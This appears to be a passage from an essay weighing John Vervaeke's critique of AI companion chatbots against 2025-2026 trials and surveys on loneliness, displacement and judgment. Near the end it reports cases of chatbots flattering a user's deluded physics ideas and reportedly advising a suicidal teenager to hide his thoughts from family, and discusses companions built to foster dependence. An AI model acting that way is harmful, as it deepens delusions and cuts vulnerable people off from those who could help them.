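On Minter Dialogue, Vervaeke described an informal test. He asks students in satisfying relationships whether they would want to know that their partner was cheating, even if knowing would destroy the relationship. He says 99 percent raise their hands and explain that otherwise it "wouldn't be real." But a cheating partner deceives people, while the woman knows she is talking to a program. A closer parallel to cheating would be learning that a pen pal of two years was a chatbot. The students' answers suggest that people hate to be fooled about love, but don't show whether they can be content with a one-sided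 relationship they have knowingly chosen.

### From "it does not care" to "she is harmed"

In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius agrees that companion chatbots cannot care about anyone, at least for now, and so cannot be ideal friends. But she argues that plenty of human friendships are not ideal either and still do people good. Chatbots can be fun and give useful advice, and they help some people get better at talking with their human friends. If Tiberius is right, the woman is missing something valuable because her companion doesn't care about her, but that alone doesn't mean the companion has made her worse off.

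Vervaeke needs a further premise to get from one to the other, and his comparison with junk food suggests one. Junk food does most harm when it replaces meals. According to Pereira (2025), in *In the News*, the psychologist Paul Bloom, a colleague at Toronto, similarly argues that companions might undermine essential parts of what makes us human by filling the void that loneliness leaves. Bloom calls loneliness "a little like a toothache of the soul," and the simile can be extended. A toothache sends people to the dentist, so someone whose painkiller worked too well could lose the tooth. But this harm doesn't depend on whether the companion cares, since a machine that loved the woman might keep her at home just as effectively.

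The argument may also rest on Vervaeke's view that people are very bad at noticing their own biases and depend on others to catch them. A companion that always agrees would leave the woman's mistakes uncorrected. But whether a chatbot always agrees also depends mostly on how developers train it, since a program can contradict her without caring about her, and a devoted mother can flatter her child. Garcia's allegations about dependency and missing safeguards would be just as serious if chatbots could care.

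The companion's lack of care does harm the woman indirectly, by leaving her without a protection that friends usually provide. A friend who cared about her would notice that she had stopped going out and would push her to go, even if it meant seeing less of her. Developers could train a companion to do this, but a company that earns money from the evenings she spends chatting has a reason not to.

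### Could a wise machine be a friend?

The lecture's title includes the word "never," but Vervaeke limits the claim to the "current paradigm of AI" in his published description. Only the narrower claim fits his 2023 view that engineers might in principle build a machine with needs of its own. He can therefore warn against today's chatbots and hope for silicon sages without contradicting himself.

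The two are harder to combine in practice. A machine that really cared would have its own concerns. It might be busy when the woman wanted to talk, or tell her she had talked enough for one night. It would be a better friend for that, but it would also be a worse product, so it is hard to see why a company that sells companions would want to build it.

Someone who followed Vervaeke and Coyne's advice and welcomed a current chatbot like a new family on the street would be making the mistake that Vervaeke's 2025 argument warns against. Good conversation doesn't show that a machine is a real neighbor, because chatbots already provide it. By his theory, the sign would be that the machine maintains itself and has something to lose, which nobody can check by talking to it on a phone.

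Vervaeke warns that romantic partners break down under the demand to replace God and tradition. The breakdown at least shows people that they asked too much. A silicon sage might never break down, which would make it a more tempting idol than a human partner.

### Practices in place of substitutes

Vervaeke also holds, as he discusses with palinode in the interview *Healing the Meaning–Wisdom Divide*, that modernity separated the search for meaning from the cultivation of wisdom. The practices he recommends are meant to reunite the two. The Vervaeke Foundation, which supports what it calls the scientific pursuit of wisdom, promotes these practices and set up Awaken to Meaning, an online platform where people can learn and do them with others. The platform is now independent under Taylor Barratt, and Vervaeke insists that he makes no money from it.

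Its program has four parts: dialogical, imaginal, mindful and embodied. In a dialogical session, a small group takes up a virtue such as honesty, and the members question one another about what it is and how it appears in their conversation. They practice listening and letting others find flaws in their thinking. Vervaeke says a group can reach insights none of its members could have reached alone.

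Mindfulness practices, such as meditation, train people to notice how they are framing a situation. Vervaeke compares this to taking off one's glasses and putting them back on differently. The embodied practices work through movement, and he took up tai chi. He doesn't define the imaginal practices for Hagens, but he recommends an old Stoic and Buddhist exercise that gives an idea of how imagination can help. A person pictures herself at the end of her life and asks what mattered. He argues that because nobody can control death, people stop counting what they have and start thinking about their relationships, so this might be the most useful exercise for the woman with the companion.

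He has also promoted contemplative reading. In April 2026, according to Play Podcasts' *Dr. John Vervaeke*, he talked with Adam Walker, a literary scholar who teaches the close reading of poetry as a spiritual practice. Walker's classes combine analysis with discussion and creative work on poems such as Eliot's *Four Quartets*. The aim is to restore the attention that both men think digital media weakens. AI appears in none of the episode titles listed from February to June 2026, which are about pilgrimage, poetry, Zen and a retreat in Whistler.

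### Do the practices work?

Vervaeke says the program has good scientific backing, but he cites no trial of it. He relies most on a result about reasoning in groups. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, such as A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number behind it. The answer is A and 7. Many people choose A and 4, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. By Vervaeke's figures, about 10 percent of students succeed alone. When students can talk it over, the success rate rises to 82 percent, or 84 percent in the version he gave PBS, which has groups of four.

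If those figures are right, the discussion must be doing more than spreading one clever member's answer, because when one student in ten can solve the puzzle, a random group of four has only about a 34 percent chance of including a solver. But the puzzle has a provable solution, so anyone who finds it can show the others why it is right. A group discussing honesty has no such check and can convince itself of nonsense. Vervaeke knows this, and warned PBS about "manipulative charlatans" who prey on people looking for a community.

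A smaller piece of evidence comes from two studies that Matthew Schaublin, a master's student, presented on Vervaeke's podcast. According to openpodme's *Dr. John Vervaeke*, people's accounts of feeling authentic often featured deep connection with others, not just consistency with themselves. This supports Vervaeke's view of what people are missing, but it doesn't show that his practices supply it.

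He told Hagens that four people are enough to start a group, and that people who practice in a group keep it up longer. He suggests that those with a religious background might return to it with a few others and try to renew it. He hopes such groups will spread as the early Christian house communities did, by offering a better way of living to people whom the Roman Empire treated as nobodies. He says that similar communities are forming around the world and starting to talk to one another.

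He puts much less faith in law. "You don't change cultures by introducing new legislation," he told PBS, speaking of the meaning crisis as a whole. That may be true, but a law can be useful without changing a culture. Weeks reports that since January 2026 California has required companion apps to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI. These reminders won't give lonely teenagers friends, but a legislature can require them this year, while the cultural change Vervaeke wants could take generations.

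Vervaeke reaches most of his audience through screens, so he does not object to them as such. The podcaster Jesse Damiani, in *The Meaning Crisis*, says that after some fifty hours of lectures Vervaeke had become "(parasocially) a favorite professor." That relationship was one-sided too, but it seems to have done Damiani good, and it eventually led to the two men meeting and talking for three and a half hours. Awaken to Meaning could likewise put the woman in the new city in touch with other people. But she would have to turn up at a set time and let strangers question her, and a lonely person may find that much harder than opening an app.

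## 2025 and 2026: what studies of AI companions show about his warnings

Most of the main studies of AI companions measured loneliness, which is only part of what concerns Vervaeke, and they were not designed to test his warnings. But those warnings imply that companions will displace contact with other people, weaken attention or judgment, and disturb people's spiritual lives, and evidence can bear on each claim. The trials mostly address displacement and address judgment only indirectly. Much of the evidence about spiritual life consists of individual cases.

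### Relief after a conversation

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Over the four weeks, people became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change.

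The assigned conditions made little difference. The March 2025 version reports some small effects, such as slightly more loneliness among people assigned personal topics. The abstract of another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from the conditions. In both versions, people who chose to talk longer ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and they socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The coefficients were small (0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for socializing). The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, though, and a bad month could make a person both lonelier and more talkative.

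*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) included people who had no companion, and its results favor the companions. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, with a stranger, on YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness on a 100-point scale fell from about 34 to 27 after the chatbot and from 38 to 31 after the stranger. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. The researchers excluded about half the sample for failing a comprehension question, which left only 54 people in the chatbot group, but the results held when they put the excluded people back.

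In a longer experiment, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. They were about six points less lonely after a session than before it, or a fifth of a standard deviation. Loneliness also fell over the week, but it fell at least as fast among people who only filled in a daily questionnaire. The clearest benefit is therefore the drop during each conversation, and the experiment doesn't show how long it lasts.

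Feeling heard seems to explain much of the relief. De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and an unemotional assistant by 2.1, while a bot mostly limited to arithmetic and grammar did not reduce it. People can evidently get comfort from a machine that doesn't care about them. Vervaeke can accept this, since he compares substitutes to junk food, which people also enjoy.

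### After two weeks or a month

If the comparison with junk food is right, people should keep wanting a companion after it stops satisfying them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues came close to testing this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking. 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

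At the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Yet people with a warm version felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than the others'. About 23 percent of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person would develop this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one.

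This is the best experimental support for Vervaeke's account of substitutes, but it has limits. "Wanting" here meant feeling sad when a conversation ended, which is much milder than addiction, and for 45 percent of participants, liking and wanting the AI increased together. The health results compare warm AI with cold AI, so they don't show how people would have fared without any AI. The warmest version also put people off. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and the researchers estimate that the typical model of 2025 was not far below that peak.

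In another trial, 296 first-semester students each spent two weeks either texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam or writing one sentence a day in a journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only those who texted a student became less lonely, and their loneliness fell by around nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam eased students' bad moods but reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

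Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners, yet students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suspects that this reciprocity is what was missing, because with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back." Vervaeke's theory implies much the same, since nobody can take the role of friend toward something that needs nothing. But Li and her colleagues did not vary whether students could give something back, so her explanation remains a guess. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out two other differences that could have favored the human partners. The paired students had met briefly in person, and Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations.

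Other trials are less discouraging. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days of chatting with 21 days of word games and found no overall difference in loneliness or in relationships with family and friends. The people who chatted reported a growing desire to connect with others during the first two weeks. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial of Flourish, a well-being app, in which the gains came mainly through positive feelings such as calm and vigor. Developers can apparently build an app that helps people somewhat, which fits the view that much of the harm depends on design.

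### Do chatbots displace people?

The most direct evidence of displacement comes from people who mostly weren't using AI for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, half for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and its members saw other people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 who answered.

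These effects are small, and mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Participants also knew what they had given up, which could have affected their answers. But the two weeks without AI were assigned at random, so the result is better evidence of cause than any survey of heavy users.

The result is also slightly odd for Vervaeke. About 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some of those who went without it said they had asked friends, family or colleagues instead. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fix a dripping tap isn't mistaking it for a friend, but she no longer asks her neighbor. If Zhao and colleagues are right, AI can weaken ties without simulating a relationship, by giving people fewer small reasons to turn to one another. That fits his concern for community better than his argument about modal confusion, and restrictions on companion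 apps would not prevent it.

The longest studies of AI companions are surveys. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and followed up with 439 of them about a year later. At follow-up, those who used chatbots more intensely spent less time with people in person (a coefficient of −0.17), and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. After accounting for time with people, the researchers found no significant direct link between chatbot use and well-being. We would expect this pattern if chatbots displaced time with people. But the researchers measured current use, time with people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so the order could be different. For example, a person whose friends have moved away may turn to a chatbot because she is already alone.

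*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* addresses more directly whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. The researchers surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries, four times in a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. People who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The influence may well run both ways, but each direction showed up on a different measure, and the researchers call their analysis exploratory.

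People's preferences about whom to talk to also change. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, went back to the 981 people in the four-week ChatGPT trial. The share who would talk to an AI about personal issues had risen from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, while the share who would talk to a human had fallen from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. People could choose both. The shift toward AI came mostly from those whose conversations had been personal or open-ended.

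That trial had no group without AI, but Shi and colleagues also ran shorter experiments that isolate the cause better. They randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with an AI or with another participant. Afterward, 70 percent of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a person. The human alternative was always a stranger, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot can compete with an old friend.

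### Where "pseudo-intimacy" comes from

Some researchers call what companions offer "pseudo-intimacy," a term that comes from their literature rather than from Vervaeke. In *Emotional AI and the Rise of Pseudo-Intimacy*, Babu, Joseph and colleagues (2025) define it as a simulated experience of mutual emotional connection, in which the user perceives reciprocity although the machine has no real concern for her. Their article, an opinion piece in *Frontiers in Psychology*, has no new data. They build on the older idea of a parasocial relationship, the one-sided attachment that people form to a celebrity or a fictional character, and add that a chatbot answers back. *Social and ethical impact of emotional AI advancement* (2024), an opinion article in the same journal, had already used the term in its subtitle.

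Babu and colleagues present dependence and withdrawal from other people as predictions to test, because long-term data did not yet exist. The year-long surveys have since begun to supply some. Pseudo-intimacy, as Babu and colleagues define it, requires an illusion, so a user who never forgets that her companion feels nothing might escape it. She could still have what Vervaeke calls modal confusion, because a person can know exactly what she is consuming and be wrong about what she needs. Reminders that a companion is a machine might therefore reduce pseudo-intimacy without reducing modal confusion.

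### Bloom's case for companions

In *What’s Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (Nautilus, 2025), Paul Bloom asks readers to imagine being 80 with dementia and having no visits from family. People find you hard to talk to because you repeat yourself, but a chatbot would talk to you for hours, and Bloom asks, "What could be better?"

Bloom thinks companions can do harm. He says that a real person has an intrinsic value a chatbot lacks, and that people improve through friction with others who disagree with them and have their own things to say. He worries most about young people, who don't improve without pushback. He also thinks loneliness is a useful signal. These views are consistent, because a signal is useful only to someone who can act on it. A lonely student can join a club, but the woman with dementia may have no way to find company, so she loses much less when her pain is relieved.

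Vervaeke shares most of Bloom's worries, including the one about friction, but he gives comfort less weight. Bloom weighs comfort as a benefit against the risks, whereas Vervaeke asks what kind of person a relationship helps someone become. That question applies better to the student than to the woman with dementia, who is unlikely to be using a chatbot to avoid growing up. In her case Bloom has the stronger argument. Vervaeke could reply that a society in which nobody visits her is what he means by a meaning crisis, and that her relatives may feel less guilty about staying away once she has a chatbot. That fear is reasonable, but these trials measured only chatbot users, not their families.

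The evidence on isolated people is thin. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users. Among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, intense use was associated with lower well-being, and the link was strongest among those who used the app mainly for companionship. These are the people Bloom hopes to help, so the finding should worry him, but a single survey can't show whether they would have been even worse off without the app. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on the student texting trial, said companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. A trial among people who rarely have visitors would test that better than another trial with students.

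### Attention and judgment

None of the companion trials measured wisdom in Vervaeke's sense or tested whether people reason worse after months of relying on a chatbot, but a few of their results are indirectly relevant.

The evidence on attention comes from the comments of people who gave up AI for two weeks. Zhao and colleagues found that 8.5 percent of the comments mentioned feeling more present or genuine in conversation, and 9.2 percent mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. These are impressions from people who knew they were supposed to be living without AI, and most mentioned neither effect. Two weeks later, the same group also felt more competent and more in charge of their lives (0.18 standard deviations on each measure), but feeling competent is not the same as judging well, as Vervaeke would agree.

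In the trial of warm and cold chatbots, people relied on the warm versions more, by 2.7 points on a 100-point scale that covered things like acting on the AI's advice, but did not rate them as any more helpful. Friendliness itself seems to have increased people's trust, much as the beer advertisement works in Vervaeke's account of self-deception. However, the effect was small, and Kirk and colleagues did not check whether the advice was bad.

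People who come to think better of AI are not necessarily deceiving themselves. In the five-minute experiments, people who had wanted a human listener but got an AI found it more supportive than they had expected, and they may have corrected a prejudice. But people who had chosen the AI felt more empathy from it than people who had not, although a language model rated its messages to both groups as equally empathetic. So how well people feel a chatbot understands them depends partly on what they hoped to find.

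Bloom's worry about flattery comes closest to Vervaeke's own concern about mistakes that nobody corrects. To test it, researchers could give people either a flattering chatbot or one that argues back, and check months later which group was better at noticing its own mistakes. This would measure only part of wisdom as Vervaeke describes it, because he also includes the strength of a person's connection to reality, for which there is no agreed scale.

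### Delusions and spiritual life

Vervaeke predicted in 2023 that AI would unsettle religious ideas of what a person is. The nearest experimental evidence is about the belief that AI is conscious, which is neither a religion nor a delusion. After a month, people who used a warm chatbot agreed more strongly that AI is really conscious and has feelings than people who used a cold one, by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no such effect, and most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. Vervaeke had expected the disturbance to come from machines matching human abilities. But people found the warm and cold chatbots about equally helpful, so a chatbot may not need to be especially capable to change what people believe has a mind.

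The evidence on delusions is mainly anecdotal. Nautilus recounts a *New York Times* report about a man whom a chatbot convinced that his deluded ideas about physics were revolutionary. A user who came to believe that a chatbot had given her a divine mission would be closer to what Vervaeke fears, but her story would have the same limits as evidence. It could not show how many people have long spiritual conversations with chatbots without harm. Someone already becoming manic may well talk all night to anything that answers, so her story also could not show whether the chatbot made her ill.

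Bloom adds that the number of bad cases means little without a comparison. He would ask whether people become deluded more often after talking to a chatbot than after talking to a therapist, a mother or a best friend. Case reports can't answer that, and they can't show how common spiritual delusions are among users. They can still reveal faults that need fixing. Bloom said that a chatbot that reportedly advised a suicidal teenager to hide his thoughts from his family should be fixed immediately, even if no one knows how often such cases occur.

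The meditation teacher Vince Horn draws on Vervaeke's idea that wisdom and foolishness depend on the same process, selective attention, and so allows that chatbots may help some people spiritually and harm others. A person may feel equally certain whether that process has given her an insight or misled her, so her report that a conversation was profound can't show which happened. Better signs would be how she lives in the following weeks and whether she still lets other people tell her she is wrong.
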